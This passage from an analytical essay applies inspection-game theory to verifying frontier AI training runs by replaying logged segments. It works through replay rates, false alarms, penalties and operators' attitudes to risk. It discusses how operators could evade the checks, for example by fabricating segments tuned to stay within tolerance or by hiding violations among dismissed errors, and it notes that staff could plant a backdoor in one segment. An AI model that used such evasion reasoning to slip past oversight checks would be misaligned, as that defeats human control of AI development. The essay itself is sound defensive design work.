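If the announcement works, the inspector pays for every replay and finds no violations year after year. Replaying an honest run after it has finished prevents no harm, and the inspector would save money by declaring the log correct without replaying the run. An operator who expects the inspector to do this has no reason to believe the announced rate.

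Writing the replay rate into the agreement would help hold the inspector to it. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, assume that the inspector notifies the other side of its safeguards procedures, and extend the analysis to inspections that can raise false alarms. A treaty could require the inspector to replay 5.3% of every declared run and to publish how many segments it had replayed. It would also have to oblige the operator to supply the data, since the inspector can't keep its promise without access. Even with these terms, a government that wants to save money on computing time can fall behind on audits without renouncing the agreement.

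Paying for the capacity in advance would reduce that temptation. If the inspector owns chips that it may use only for replay, skipping an audit saves little more than electricity. If this cuts the avoidable cost of an audit from $2 million to $200,000, even an inspector with no binding commitment would find audits worthwhile as long as operators cheated in more than 0.33% of runs, instead of 3.3%. Funded capacity therefore helps even when the operator doubts the promise. The operator can also see whether the inspector has enough chips for the announced rate. For example, a promise to replay 20% of a run is not credible if the inspector has only enough chips to replay 2%.

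The random draw could also be public. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could specify an overall inspection frequency and a public randomisation device. For replay, the two sides could combine the hash of the finished log with a random number that a third party publishes afterwards. Anyone could then work out which segments the inspector has to replay, so the inspector could not skip any of them unnoticed or choose segments for what they reveal about the operator's methods.

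A public draw does not prove that the inspector recomputed anything. An inspector could request the right segments and report that they matched without replaying them. Records from a computing cluster that both sides have vetted might provide that proof, because they would show what the cluster ran.

Reputation is another possible source of credibility. *Inspection games with long-run inspectors* (Andreozzi, 2010) models a long-run inspector facing a population of short-run offenders. The inspector can have a reason to keep checking now so that later offenders expect checks. This probably helps less in frontier AI, where the same few operators would face the inspector repeatedly and could also accept a loss now to influence the inspector's later behaviour.

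### Few inspections over many periods

An inspector may be bound to a fixed number of visits instead of a rate. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) studies an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as products from an assembly line under a limit on military production, or earth tremors under a ban on nuclear tests. *On the Inspection Game*, by Ferguson and Melolidakis, retells the problem as a game between a customs inspector and a smuggler, who knows how many inspections there will be and learns of each one as it happens.

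The simplest case has two periods and one inspection. The operator can cheat once, and an inspection in the same period is certain to expose it. The operator's payoffs depend on what both sides do in period 1:

| | Operator cheats in period 1 | Operator waits |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects in period 1 | −*F* | *G*, by cheating in period 2 |
| Inspector saves the inspection | *G* | 0, because period 2 is certain to be inspected |

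An inspector who always used the visit in period 1 would leave period 2 unguarded, and one who always saved it would leave period 1 unguarded. The best plan is to use it in period 1 with some probability *s*:

1. Cheating in period 1 brings (1 − *s*)*G* − *sF* on average.
2. Waiting brings *sG*, because the operator can cheat safely in period 2 if the inspector has already used its visit.
3. The two are equal when *s* = *G*/(2*G* + *F*), and the operator then expects *G*²/(2*G* + *F*).

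If gain and penalty are both $100 million, the inspector uses its visit in period 1 with probability 1/3, and the operator expects $33 million. With a penalty of $5 billion, the operator still expects $1.9 million. No finite penalty reduces the operator's expected payoff to zero, because the operator can wait until the inspector has used its visit and then cheat without risk. Announcing *s* in advance does not remove this opportunity. Von Stengel shows that under leadership the operator complies while inspections remain and cheats once they run out, so violations still happen but the inspector never catches one.

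Replay can avoid this problem because a log lets the inspector look back. Suppose the two periods are the two halves of a training run, and the inspector picks one half at random to check after the operator has completed both and committed to the log. The operator has to decide where to cheat without knowing which half will be checked, so *p* is 1/2 and any penalty above the gain deters cheating. If replaying a fabricated half exposes it only nine times in ten, *p* is 0.45 and the penalty has to exceed 1.2*G*.

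How much the operator gains from seeing the inspections depends on the penalty. If getting caught is no worse than complying, the operator in the two-period game expects *G*/2 whether or not it can see the inspection. Ferguson and Melolidakis note that in this case both players can ignore what they learn along the way, however many periods there are. When the penalty is serious, seeing the inspections helps the operator much more, because it can wait for a safe moment.

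Von Stengel's formulas also cover longer games. The table below gives the operator's expected payoff from one violation over ten periods when the gain and the penalty are each $100 million.

| Inspections in ten periods | Operator sees each inspection as it happens | Inspector draws the periods after the log is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +$82 million | +$80 million |
| 3 | +$48 million | +$40 million |
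| 5 | +$20 million | $0 |
| 8 | +$0.9 million | −$60 million |

With a single inspection, cheating is so safe that it hardly matters whether the operator can watch inspections as they happen. With five, the operator is indifferent between cheating and complying if the inspector draws the sample after the run, but expects to gain $20 million by cheating if it can watch. Eight visible inspections still don't fully deter cheating in theory, but the operator has less than a 1% chance of seeing the inspector run out early, so it would not cheat if preparing to do so cost even $1 million.

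Dresher considered an operator who cheats once and one who cheats as often as possible. Von Stengel extends the game to any number of violations of different value, such as a series of thefts of nuclear material, the last of which provides enough for a bomb. The inspector usually doesn't know how many earlier thefts succeeded. Von Stengel proves that if the penalty for each attempt is proportional to what that attempt would have gained, the inspector doesn't need to know. With three periods, one inspection and a penalty equal to the gain, the inspector should inspect in the first period with probability 1/4 whether the operator plans one violation or two. Under a flat penalty, the best inspection rate would depend on how many violations had already succeeded.

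Concealing the inspections is another remedy. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) associates visible inspections with site visits and invisible ones with instruments or remote surveillance. In an earlier article by Avenhaus, the operator gains more the longer a violation goes unnoticed. A thorough inspection at the end of each year is certain to find any violation, and the inspector can make one reliable check before then. If the operator can see this check, the inspector should make it at mid-year, and the penalty has to exceed 50% of the gain from a full year of cheating to deter cheating. If the operator can't see it, the inspector should choose the date at random, and a penalty above about 37% of that gain is enough.

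An inspector that cannot hide its visits can replace the fixed number of visits with a fixed probability. If each of ten periods has a 50% chance of inspection, regardless of earlier inspections, the operator never knows that the remaining periods will not be inspected. The average is still five inspections, but the inspector needs capacity for more. If it had capacity for only eight, it would run out before the last period about 2% of the time.

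Replay does not need this extra capacity. The inspector can require the operator to commit to its log every month, then replay the same announced share of that month's segments. The inspector's workload is then predictable, and the operator cannot use one month's draw to predict the next. Waiting until the end of a run to draw segments could delay exposure of a violation by months, and a forbidden model might exist by then.

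## Setting the replay rate when honest runs can also fail

So far, an honest operator has had nothing to fear from an audit. But chips round differently, so an honest segment sometimes fails the comparison. Suppose that in the running example each replay of an honest segment fails with probability 0.001. An audit of *n* replays passes an honest run only if every one of them passes, so the false-alarm probability is

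*a* = 1 − 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>

| Segments replayed | Detection probability *p* | False-alarm probability *a* |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17% | 9.5% |
| 500 | 60% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 85% | 63% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 86% |

If each replay of an honest run has a one in a thousand chance of failing, an audit of 500 replays will raise a false alarm in about four out of ten honest runs.

### Two settings

The inspector chooses how many segments to replay and how large a difference to tolerate in each comparison. Replaying more segments raises both *p* and *a*. At low replay rates, each extra replay adds about 0.18 percentage points to *p* and 0.1 to *a*, so the inspector cannot improve the ratio of *p* to *a* by replaying more or fewer segments, but changing the tolerance does alter it.

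*Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (O'Neill, 1991) describes this trade-off with a curve that seismologists use to tell nuclear tests from earthquakes. The horizontal axis is the chance of accusing an innocent party, and the vertical axis is the chance of accusing a guilty one. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the tolerance is unlimited and nothing fails, so there are no false alarms and no detections. As the tolerance tightens, the curve climbs steeply at first because the largest discrepancies nearly all come from cheating. It then flattens as more honest rounding errors exceed the tolerance, and ends at the top right, where everything fails. A test no better than chance would follow the diagonal between these corners.

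A high detection probability alone doesn't show that a test is good, since an inspector who always raises an alarm catches every cheat. O'Neill criticises US officials for rating treaties by detection probability alone. In 1979 Defense Secretary Harold Brown described a scale on which a 90% to 100% chance of detecting a violation counted as "high confidence", whatever the rate of false alarms.

Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, compared two ways of setting the tolerance for checking a finished model's output. One was a theoretical limit on rounding error. The other was three times the largest difference they measured between four types of chip, to leave a safety margin. For language models, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits. They then tried to change a model's answer by altering its intermediate results without exceeding the tolerance.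 Every attempt failed under the measured tolerance. Under the theoretical limits, up to 2.4% succeeded against one language model, and up to 59% against another when they used the most conservative version of the limit.

The tighter tolerance raised no alarm on 1,000 honest inputs, but a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce the same result 37% of the time. The rate may also be different in training, because each step builds on the rounding errors of the last.

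### The inspection game with false alarms

Avenhaus adds false alarms to the treaty game by assigning each side a loss when one occurs. An honest operator loses *K*, the clearing cost, which might consist of delays, legal fees and staff time. The inspector also loses something, though less than it would from a violation. *K* has to be smaller than the penalty *F*, so that a wrongly accused operator loses less than one caught cheating.

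Without a binding commitment, some cheating now remains even if replays cost nothing, because audits would produce only false alarms if every operator complied. Suppose a false alarm costs the inspector $5 million and, as before, exposing a violation prevents $100 million of harm. With 500 replays per audit, operators cheat in 3.2% of runs even if computing is free. If each audit also costs the inspector $2 million in computing, they cheat in 6.4% of runs, compared with 3.3% without false alarms.

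Inspector leadership again removes the cheating, but the inspector now announces a false-alarm rate. The operator compares two payoffs:

1. Complying brings −*aK* on average, because false alarms cost money.
2. Cheating brings (1 − *p*)*G* − *pF*.
3. Complying is better if −*aK* > (1 − *p*)*G* − *pF*, which rearranges to *p* > (*G* + *aK*)/(*G* + *F*).

The term *aK* raises the deterrence threshold because false alarms make honesty less attractive. The inspector cannot avoid this by setting *a* to zero, because the test would then never raise an alarm and would catch no one. The inspector should choose the lowest false-alarm rate at which the operator does at least as well by complying as by cheating. The operator cheats at any lower rate, and a higher rate adds false alarms without increasing compliance.

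Suppose *G* and *F* are both $100 million and *K* is $10 million. The inspector has to replay about 400 segments instead of 380, and a third of honest runs raise an alarm. If *K* is $100 million, it has to replay about 800 segments, which raises the false-alarm probability to 55%. Some of the extra replays are then needed only to offset the burden that the replays themselves impose.

Avenhaus and Okada show that the inspector can use the same condition for a series of checks if the payoffs don't depend on when an alarm occurs, because only the overall probabilities of a miss and a false alarm then matter. If timing does matter, they show that under certain assumptions the inspector can compare the average time before an alarm for an honest operator and for a cheat. With monthly audits of 100 replays each, an honest operator would go about ten months on average before a false alarm. One that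 fabricated 20 segments every month would be exposed after about six, leaving aside alarms from its honest segments.

### What happens after an alarm

In Avenhaus's game, only honest operators face false alarms. But in the running example, 9,980 of a cheat's 10,000 segments are honest, and any of them can fail too. The effect on the penalty depends on what the inspector does after an alarm. Suppose that the inspector replays 100 segments, so that *p* is 0.1654 and *a* is 0.0952, and that *K* equals *G*. An honest operator expects to lose *aK* in every case.

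| Who faces false alarms, and what follows | Cheat's average payoff | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| Only honest operators face them | (1 − *p*)*G* − *pF* | 5.6*G* |
| Both do, and the inspector clears only the flagged segment | (1 − *p*)*G* − *pF* − *aK* | 5.0*G* |
| Both do, and any alarm opens the whole run to investigation | (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)*G* − [1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)]*F* | 3.5*G* |

Setting each payoff equal to −*aK* gives the penalty:

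1. If only honest operators face false alarms, *F* = [(1 − *p*)*G* + *aK*]/*p*. With *K* = *G*, this is (0.8346 + 0.0952)/0.1654, or about 5.6*G*.
2. If both face them and the inspector clears only the flagged segment, *aK* appears on both sides and cancels. That leaves *F* = (1 − *p*)*G*/*p*, which is 0.8346/0.1654, or about 5.0*G*, the same as without false alarms.
3. If any alarm leads to a full investigation that always finds the fraud, a cheat escapes only if no segment of either kind fails. The chance of this is 0.8346 × 0.9048 = 0.7551, so the cheat gets caught with probability 0.2449. The penalty is (0.7551 + 0.0952)/0.2449, or about 3.5*G*.

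With a clearing cost of a tenth of *G*, the three penalties are 5.1*G*, 5.0*G* and 3.1*G*. The convention about who faces false alarms then hardly affects the penalty, but a full investigation still changes it a lot.

That investigation would be expensive, since replaying all 10,000 segments costs $40 million at the earlier price of $2 million for 500 replays. Investigating 9.5% of honest runs this way would cost an average of $3.8 million per run. If the inspector clears only flagged segments, it can lower the required penalty to 3.5*G* by replaying about 40 more segments, for $160,000. A full replay would not be conclusive by itself either, because an honest run would still show about ten failures, compared with about 28 for the fraudulent run.

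The inspector could also skip the investigation and punish every alarm. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2019), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, studied cyberattacks whose source is uncertain and found that deterrence depends on how much attacking raises the attacker's chance of punishment. Parties that often suffer retaliation when innocent have less reason to stay innocent. In the running example, an alarm occurs in 24.5% of audits of the fraudulent run and 9.5% of audits of honest runs, so cheating adds only 15 percentage points to the risk of punishment. The penalty needed is again 5.0*G*, but honest operators would now lose an average of 0.48*G*, or $48 million, per run, which few companies or states would accept.

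### The fewest replays that deter

The inspector aims to keep *p* above the threshold while minimizing the total resources used for computing and clearing false alarms. The tolerance that needs the fewest replays does not necessarily minimize this total.

In the table below, the gain and the penalty are both $100 million, *K* is $10 million per audit with a false alarm, and each replay costs $4,000. False alarms affect guilty and honest operators equally, so the inspector needs a *p* of 50%. The failure rates are invented, except for those in the second row, which come from the running example.

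| Fabricated segment fails | Honest segment fails | Replays needed | False-alarm probability *a* | Total cost per honest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 1% | 352 | 97% | $11.1 million |
| 90% | 0.1% | 379 | 32% | $4.7 million |
| 70% | 0.01% | 487 | 5% | $2.4 million |
| 50% | 0.001% | 682 | 0.7% | $2.8 million |

The strictest tolerance needs the fewest replays but is the most expensive, because almost every honest run raises an alarm. The loosest tolerance almost eliminates the cost of clearing honest runs, but the extra replays it requires cost more than this saves. The best choice here is a tolerance that misses 30% of the fabricated segments, combined with more replays.

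These figures assume a fixed chance of catching a fabricated segment. But an operator who knows the tolerance could design fabrications to stay within it, and a loose tolerance makes that easier. The inspector would then need to know how often the comparison catches the best fabrication the operator could make, which may be much harder to measure than how often honest segments fail.

### Replaying a failed segment again

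The inspector can separate chance errors from fraud by replaying every failed segment once more and raising an alarm only if it fails again. If the errors are independent, an honest segment fails both replays with probability 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, and a fabricated one does so with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

At 500 replays, the false-alarm probability falls from 39% to 0.05%, while *p* falls only from 60% to 56%. The second replay adds very little cost, because an audit of an honest run needs one only about every other time. To bring *p* to 50%, the inspector needs 421 initial replays instead of 379, but the total cost per honest run falls from $4.7 million to $1.7 million, which is lower than the cost of a single replay at any tolerance in the table.

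An inspector who has made no binding commitment also benefits, because audits that rarely accuse honest operators are less troublesome and the inspector is more willing to carry them out. With 500 replays per audit, cheating falls from 6.4% to 3.6% of runs.

All this assumes that the errors are independent. If a fault in the inspector's software makes an honest segment fail, the same software will probably make it fail again. If half of all honest failures have a persistent cause, the second replay lowers the false-alarm probability at 500 replays only to 22%. If a tenth do, it lowers it to about 5%. Misses may persist too, since a fabrication that fails once will often fail again. In that case, the second replay lowers *p* by less than the four percentage points calculated above.

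A fault can also affect many segments of the same run. If the failure rate is 0.001 because every segment fails in one honest run in a thousand, the false-alarm probability is only 0.1%, however many segments the inspector replays. But in that run, a second replay would confirm every failure, and the result would look like large-scale fraud.

Cankaya proposes repeating the computation on at least three separate sets of computers: one trusted by the operator, one by the inspector and one by a third party. They would come from different suppliers and share as little code as possible. This guards against faults in any one system, but it would not correct a mistake in the operator's log. To reproduce a computation exactly, the inspector needs to know the type of chip, the software versions, how the work was divided between chips, and how much data the chips processed at a time. If the log is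 wrong about any of these, all three systems can produce the same mismatch.

A confirming test that relies on different evidence avoids this problem. O'Neill's example is a treaty that allows inspectors to drill for radioactivity wherever seismic instruments indicate a nuclear test. An earthquake can produce a seismic signal like an explosion's, but it will not put radioactive material in the ground. For training runs, a memorisation test on the flagged segment's data might serve the same purpose.

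### Whether planners can ignore false alarms

Avenhaus and Krieger (2011) concluded in *Unannounced Interim Inspections* that false alarms "may be ignored" for planning purposes. As in Avenhaus's earlier model of yearly inspections, a cheat gains more the longer the cheating goes unnoticed, but in this model a nuclear plant receives two surprise inspections before the thorough one at the end of the year. False alarms affect the best inspection dates only through the expected cost of a false alarm divided by the gain from cheating (*aK*/*G* in the terms used here), which Avenhaus and Krieger expect to be very small.

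Their numerical example sets the ratio to 0.1 and gives each surprise inspection a 50% chance of finding a violation. Without false alarms, the inspector should visit after 3 and 6 months. When false alarms are possible, their formulas put the visits at about 2 and 4.5 months. The penalty needed to deter cheating also rises, from 50% to 62.5% of the gain from a full year of cheating.

For replay, the ratio depends mostly on whether the inspector confirms failures with a second replay. With *K* at $10 million and *G* at $100 million, an audit of 500 replays has a ratio of 0.04. A second replay with independent errors reduces it to 0.00005, which planners could safely ignore. If *K* is as large as *G*, perhaps because an alarm delays the release of an important model, the ratio without a second replay is 0.39. An inspector who ignored false alarms would then set the penalty at 0.66*G*. Under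 Avenhaus and Krieger's assumption that cheats face no false alarms, it should be 1.3*G*. They acknowledge that this assumption is "not a trivial" one.

### Why a better check can leave more doubt

In the 1980s, officials in the Reagan administration wanted arms-control verification to produce unambiguous evidence. O'Neill argued that this was the wrong goal, because a better system can leave an inspector less sure what an alarm means. When the other side knows the system is good, it is less likely to cheat, so an alarm is more likely to be a mistake.

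O'Neill's model has an inspector who sees a signal of guilt or innocence and decides whether to accuse, and a state that decides whether to cheat. The inspector doesn't know exactly how much the state would gain. O'Neill compares two systems:

| | Original system | Improved system |
|---|---|---|
| Signals guilt when the state has cheated | 30% | 76% |
| Signals guilt when the state has complied | 20% | 10% |
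| Chance that the state cheats | 53% | 12% |
| Chance that it has cheated, given a signal of guilt | 63% | 50% |

With the improved system, a guilty state is 7.6 times as likely as an innocent one to set off an alarm, up from 1.5 times, so an alarm is about five times stronger as evidence of guilt. But the odds that the state has cheated at all fall by a factor of almost nine. Because that drop is larger, an alarm leaves the inspector less certain than before the improvement that the state cheated. The inspector is still better off, because there is far less cheating and a signal of innocence is much more trustworthy.

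This result is possible but depends on the numbers, and replaying failed segments has the opposite effect in the running example. Without a binding commitment, an alarm after a single failure at 500 replays means only a 12% chance that the operator cheated. If an alarm also requires a second replay to fail, and errors are independent, the chance is 98%. It rises because an alarm becomes nearly 600 times stronger as evidence, while the odds of cheating before any alarm only roughly halve.

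If an inspector announces its policy in advance and every operator complies as a result, then every alarm is false, and the inspector knows it. O'Neill therefore doubts models that assume commitment, because they require the inspector to accuse a party that it believes to be innocent. The inspector must be bound not only to a replay rate but also to following up each alarm, even when it expects to find nothing. This is easier to accept if an alarm leads to an investigation that can clear the operator than if it leads directly to a penalty.

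In a related result, Baliga and colleagues find that a defender who can commit in advance deters attacks better, but should not promise to retaliate more after every signal. As attacks become rarer, some signals are more likely to be false alarms, and the defender may do better to retaliate less after those. They also find that reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence, whereas detecting more attacks can weaken it if the newly detected ones are hard to attribute. The defender then hesitates to retaliate after any signal that might point to the wrong party.

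A failed replay shows whose log is wrong, but a chip supplier, a cloud company or a saboteur could have caused the error. Baliga and colleagues describe how the US Defense Department first blamed Iraq for a series of intrusions into its networks in 1998. It sent a team to Abu Dhabi, but the team found only servers relaying the attacks. The attackers were two teenagers in San Francisco and one in Israel.

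### Hiding among errors that the inspector dismisses

A reader commenting on Cankaya's 2026 draft objects that cheats can get away with violations even when they are sampled, by making them look like ordinary errors and waiting until false alarms have led the inspector to dismiss anomalies. The reader argues that agreeing on a political procedure for alarms cannot solve this, because the test's false-alarm rate limits how well any procedure can tell fraud from error.

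In the running example, with 500 replays, no second replay and operators cheating in 6.4% of runs, almost nine out of ten alarms concern honest runs. If the inspector grows tired of false alarms and dismisses 90% of all alarms without investigation, the penalty needed to deter cheating rises from 0.66*G* to about 16*G*.

This kind of dismissal helped the Stuxnet computer worm damage centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant for more than a year. According to Baliga and colleagues, the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineering or domestic sabotage, and European researchers eventually discovered the worm.

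The objection is strongest against tests that rely on judgement. It was aimed mainly at Cankaya's "inspector agents", AI models that would read records of a computation and decide whether its purpose was forbidden. If such a model wrongly flags a legitimate use, there may be no way to settle the matter. With replay, investigators can collect evidence that the first comparison did not contain. The limit in the comment applies if they only repeat the same test.

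Cankaya's draft distinguishes three problems that would stop a check. If the operator cannot produce the requested data, or the data does not match its earlier hash, the operator fails outright. If the recomputed result differs from the logged one, an investigation follows. If the inspecting computers get different results from each other, they release no result and the discrepancy is investigated. The draft does not specify what an investigation would involve, so it does not yet answer the objection.

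The investigation could use the method in Yao and colleagues' system, where the two sides divide a disputed computation into parts, find the first part on which they disagree, and repeat this until a single mathematical operation remains. A small committee can then recompute that operation. This procedure shows where the results diverge but not whether anyone intended the difference.

The operator's ability to explain a mismatch may be better evidence of intent. Cankaya argues that inspectors can reproduce a computation exactly if they know all the relevant settings. If an honest mismatch comes from a wrong log entry, correcting the entry should remove it, whereas a fabricated segment should still fail under any plausible settings. The inspector could therefore require the operator to find settings that reproduce the logged result, and treat failure to do so as evidence of fraud. An honest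 operator could still fail this test after a random hardware error, because correct settings cannot reproduce the error. Cankaya has demonstrated exact recomputation for a model's answers, but commenters on the draft doubt that it would be practical for training, which involves more steps and more chips.

Inspectors can also look for patterns across audits. Suppose an operator has 12 audits a year with 500 replays each and no second replays. If the inspector opens a full investigation after eight alarms, an honest operator has a 5% chance of triggering an investigation, and an operator that fabricates 20 segments in every audited run has an 86% chance. But this rule does little against an operator that cheats only once, and an operator with unusually reliable equipment could fabricate a few segments without exceeding the limit.

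## When the violator is not rational or risk-neutral

The deterrence threshold *G*/(*G* + *F*) depends on four assumptions: a single decision-maker weighs the gain against the penalty, the inspector knows both amounts, the operator knows the detection probability *p*, and the operator cares only about the average payoff. Any of these can be wrong, and some errors make cheating easier to deter than the formula implies, while others make it harder.

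### Attitudes to risk

Economists describe attitudes to risk with a utility function *u*, which gives the value an operator places on each level of wealth. For a risk-averse operator, each extra dollar is worth less than the one before, so a large loss hurts more than its size in dollars suggests. For a risk-seeking operator, each extra dollar is worth more. If the operator starts with wealth *w*, the threshold follows in three steps:

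1. Complying has the value *u*(*w*).
2. Cheating has the average value (1 − *p*)*u*(*w* + *G*) + *pu*(*w* − *F*).
3. Complying is better if *p* > [*u*(*w* + *G*) − *u*(*w*)] / [*u*(*w* + *G*) − *u*(*w* − *F*)].

Suppose a company is worth $1 billion and can gain $100 million by fabricating 20 segments. In units of $100 million, *w* is 10 and *G* is 1. The table compares a penalty of $500 million with one of $900 million.

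| Operator | Threshold, $500 million penalty | Replays needed, out of 10,000 segments | Threshold, $900 million penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse (*u* = ln *x*) | 12% | 72 | 4% |
| Risk-neutral (*u* = *x*) | 17% | 101 | 10% |
| Risk-seeking (*u* = *x*²) | 22% | 137 | 17.5% |

At a 1% replay rate, the inspector replays 100 segments and *p* is 16.5%. With the smaller penalty, this easily deters the risk-averse company but not the risk-seeking one. The risk-neutral company is almost exactly at its threshold and would gain less than $1 million on average by cheating.

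Becker's advice to replace inspections with heavier penalties works best against risk-averse operators. Raising the penalty to $900 million cuts their threshold by two thirds, but the risk-seeking company's by only a fifth. A start-up close to bankruptcy may well behave like the risk-seeking company, since its creditors would bear much of any further loss. The same gain and the $500 million penalty are small for a company worth $10 billion, so the three thresholds all lie between 16% and 17%.

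### Losing a race by complying

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, describe behaviour that a utility function of total wealth cannot capture. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, and they mind a loss about twice as much as they enjoy an equal gain. They also give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to moderate and large ones. In their experiment, 25 graduate students chose between gambles and sure amounts. The median student considered a 5% chance of losing $100 as bad as losing $8 for certain, and a 95% chance of losing $100 as bad as losing $84 for certain.

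The effect on deterrence depends on the operator's reference point. If the operator regards compliance as normal, cheating offers a possible gain and a possible loss. Tversky and Kahneman's estimates imply that it complies if

2.25 × *π*(*p*) × *F*<sup>0.88</sup> > *π*(1 − *p*) × *G*<sup>0.88</sup>

where *π* is the weight a person gives to a probability. At a 1% replay rate, the 17% chance of getting caught counts as 23%, and the 83% chance of success counts as only 64%. The penalty then has to exceed 1.3*G*, compared with 5*G* for a risk-neutral operator.

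An operator in a race may instead take its current lead as the reference point. If it complies and its rivals do not slow down, it is certain to lose that lead. Suppose undetected cheating would exactly preserve the lead. Exposure would then cost the operator both the lead and the penalty, so every outcome is a loss or a return to the starting point. The 2.25 cancels, and the operator complies only if

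*π*(*p*) × (*G* + *F*)<sup>0.88</sup> > *G*<sup>0.88</sup>

| Penalty | Threshold if risk-neutral | Threshold if compliance is normal | Threshold if compliance means losing the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the gain | 50% | 21% | 64% |
| Five times the gain | 17% | 3.5% | 14% |

When the penalty equals the gain, the operator in a race accepts odds that would deter a risk-neutral one. The students Tversky and Kahneman tested showed the same preference, finding a sure loss of $100 as bad as a 64% chance of losing $200. To deter this operator, the inspector would have to replay 5.5% of the run, instead of the 3.8% that would deter a risk-neutral one. With a penalty of five times the gain, the inspector could replay slightly less than for a risk-neutral operator, because the operator in a race exaggerates the small chance of getting caught. An agreement that visibly slows every competitor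 would also help, since the operator would no longer lose its lead by complying.

Taxpayers appear to treat compliance as normal. Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2007), in *Why Do People Pay Taxes?*, calculate that evading tax returns 91% to 98% on average at actual audit and penalty rates, yet most people pay. In their model, loss aversion and an exaggerated fear of rare audits explain why.

An inspector should not rely on that exaggerated fear. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people sometimes greatly overweight very small probabilities and sometimes ignore them, so a 1% chance of an enormous penalty might deter very well or not at all. They cite a study in which oil executives showed the same general pattern with large hypothetical sums, but a company's board or a government may decide differently from an individual. *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory* also questions whether the experimental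 evidence for the theory is as strong as its supporters claim.

### When the inspector does not know the payoffs

Weissenberger's *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (1991) models a treaty limiting the size of nuclear tests, in which the inspector is unsure what the other state wants. A "deterrable" state would like to cheat but complies if the check is good enough. A "violator" cheats whatever the inspector does, and a "complier" complies even without a check. The inspector assigns a probability to each type and decides how large a seismic reading to tolerate before accusing the state of a violation.

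If the state is likely enough to be deterrable, the inspector should choose a tolerance just tight enough to deter it. Otherwise the inspector should stop aiming for deterrence and set the tolerance according to how likely the state is to have cheated. If the state probably complied, the tolerance should be looser, which produces fewer false alarms. Weissenberger noted that this was consistent with the calls for less strict verification as American fears of the Soviet Union faded.

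If the inspector is sure that it does not face a violator, a deterring check is better than no check only if the chance of facing a deterrable state times the harm from a missed violation exceeds the false-alarm probability times the cost of a false alarm to the inspector. In the running example, an audit of 500 replays has a 39% false-alarm probability, a false alarm costs the inspector $5 million, and a missed violation does $100 million of harm. The audit is worthwhile if the operator has at least a 2% chance of being deterrable, or 4% once the $2 million of computing is included. In Weissenberger's model, which leaves out the cost of checking, dropping all checks is strictly best only if exposing a violation does nothing to limit the damage.

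Weissenberger also explains why an inspector might want a safety margin, which he calls "excess deterrence". Loosening the tolerance improves the inspector's payoff by making false alarms rarer, until the deterrable state starts to cheat and the payoff drops sharply. An inspector that aims for exactly that threshold can therefore lose a lot if it slightly misjudges the other side.

The right margin depends on the cost of each kind of error. With a penalty of $100 million and an estimated gain of $100 million, the inspector needs 379 replays. If the gain is actually $200 million, the threshold is 67% and the inspector needs 594. The extra 215 replays cost about $0.9 million. Without them, the operator cheats and has a 50% chance of escaping, which does $50 million of harm on average. Ignoring false alarms, the inspector should plan for the larger gain if it is at least 2% likely.

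Some operators will violate at any replay rate. If a single trick caps *p* at 90%, an operator that stands to gain more than nine times the penalty is a violator in Weissenberger's sense.

### What the operator believes about the audit

An operator acts on the detection probability it believes in, which may differ from the true one. Lippitz and Strait (1989), in *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, based their analysis on the inspected state's perceptions of how likely detection is and how likely, prompt and severe the response would be. They reported the view that the Soviet Union would use any means to stop an inspection from finding a violation, but thought surprise inspections could still deter violations.

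Keeping the replay rate secret makes an operator more likely to misjudge it. Suppose the gain and penalty are each $100 million and the inspector replays 5% of the run, but the operator believes the rate is 2%. The operator estimates a 30% chance of exposure and expects to gain $39 million by cheating. The true chance is 60%, so it loses $20 million on average. The inspector is also worse off, because announcing the rate would have prevented the violation, which goes undetected 40% of the time.

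*Securing Infrastructure Facilities* (2018) reaches a similar result for attacks on physical facilities. In some cases, the defender makes the same effort whether or not the attacker can observe it, but only observed effort deters every attack. Secrecy can help the inspector if the operator overestimates the inspection rate, but that advantage ends when the true rate leaks.

Even if the sampling rate is public, the operator cannot infer from it how often the comparison will expose its particular fabrication. Tversky and Kahneman report that people generally prefer known odds to unknown ones, which should discourage cheating. But they also cite evidence that people often prefer to bet on their own area of competence, even when the odds are vague. Engineers who have designed a fabrication to stay within the tolerance might therefore be more willing to bet that it will pass the comparison than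 that the random draw will miss it.

### Companies and states with divided leadership

Cankaya assumes, as a worst case, that a government and all its companies collude as a single operator. Colluders can pool their skills and resources, so their violations are harder to detect. But their common leadership can weigh the whole penalty against the whole gain, whereas in a divided organisation the person who decides to cheat may bear very little of the penalty.

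Suppose a manager will receive a $1 million bonus for finishing a training run on time. If an audit exposes fabricated segments, the company pays the fine and the manager loses $200,000 instead. The manager then expects to gain from cheating unless the chance of detection is above 83%. If the company's own gain and penalty are equal, its threshold is 50%. A 5% replay rate that gives a 60% chance of detection therefore deters the company's leadership, but the manager still expects to gain $280,000 by cheating without its approval. A manager who would lose a career worth $5 million has a threshold of 17% and might refuse an order to cheat even when cheating would be profitable for the company.

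Penalties on the company still give its leaders a reason to supervise staff, and the company can pass the penalty on by recovering bonuses or dismissing people. When the violator is a state, it is harder to make the penalty reach the people responsible. Trade sanctions, for example, may hurt exporters while the ministry that ordered the forbidden run loses nothing.

Lippitz and Strait mention insubordination as a possible cause of treaty violations but consider deterrence successful if it prevents militarily significant violations. That standard is less reassuring for AI training, where a few employees might be able to plant a backdoor in a single segment.

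### AI systems as violators

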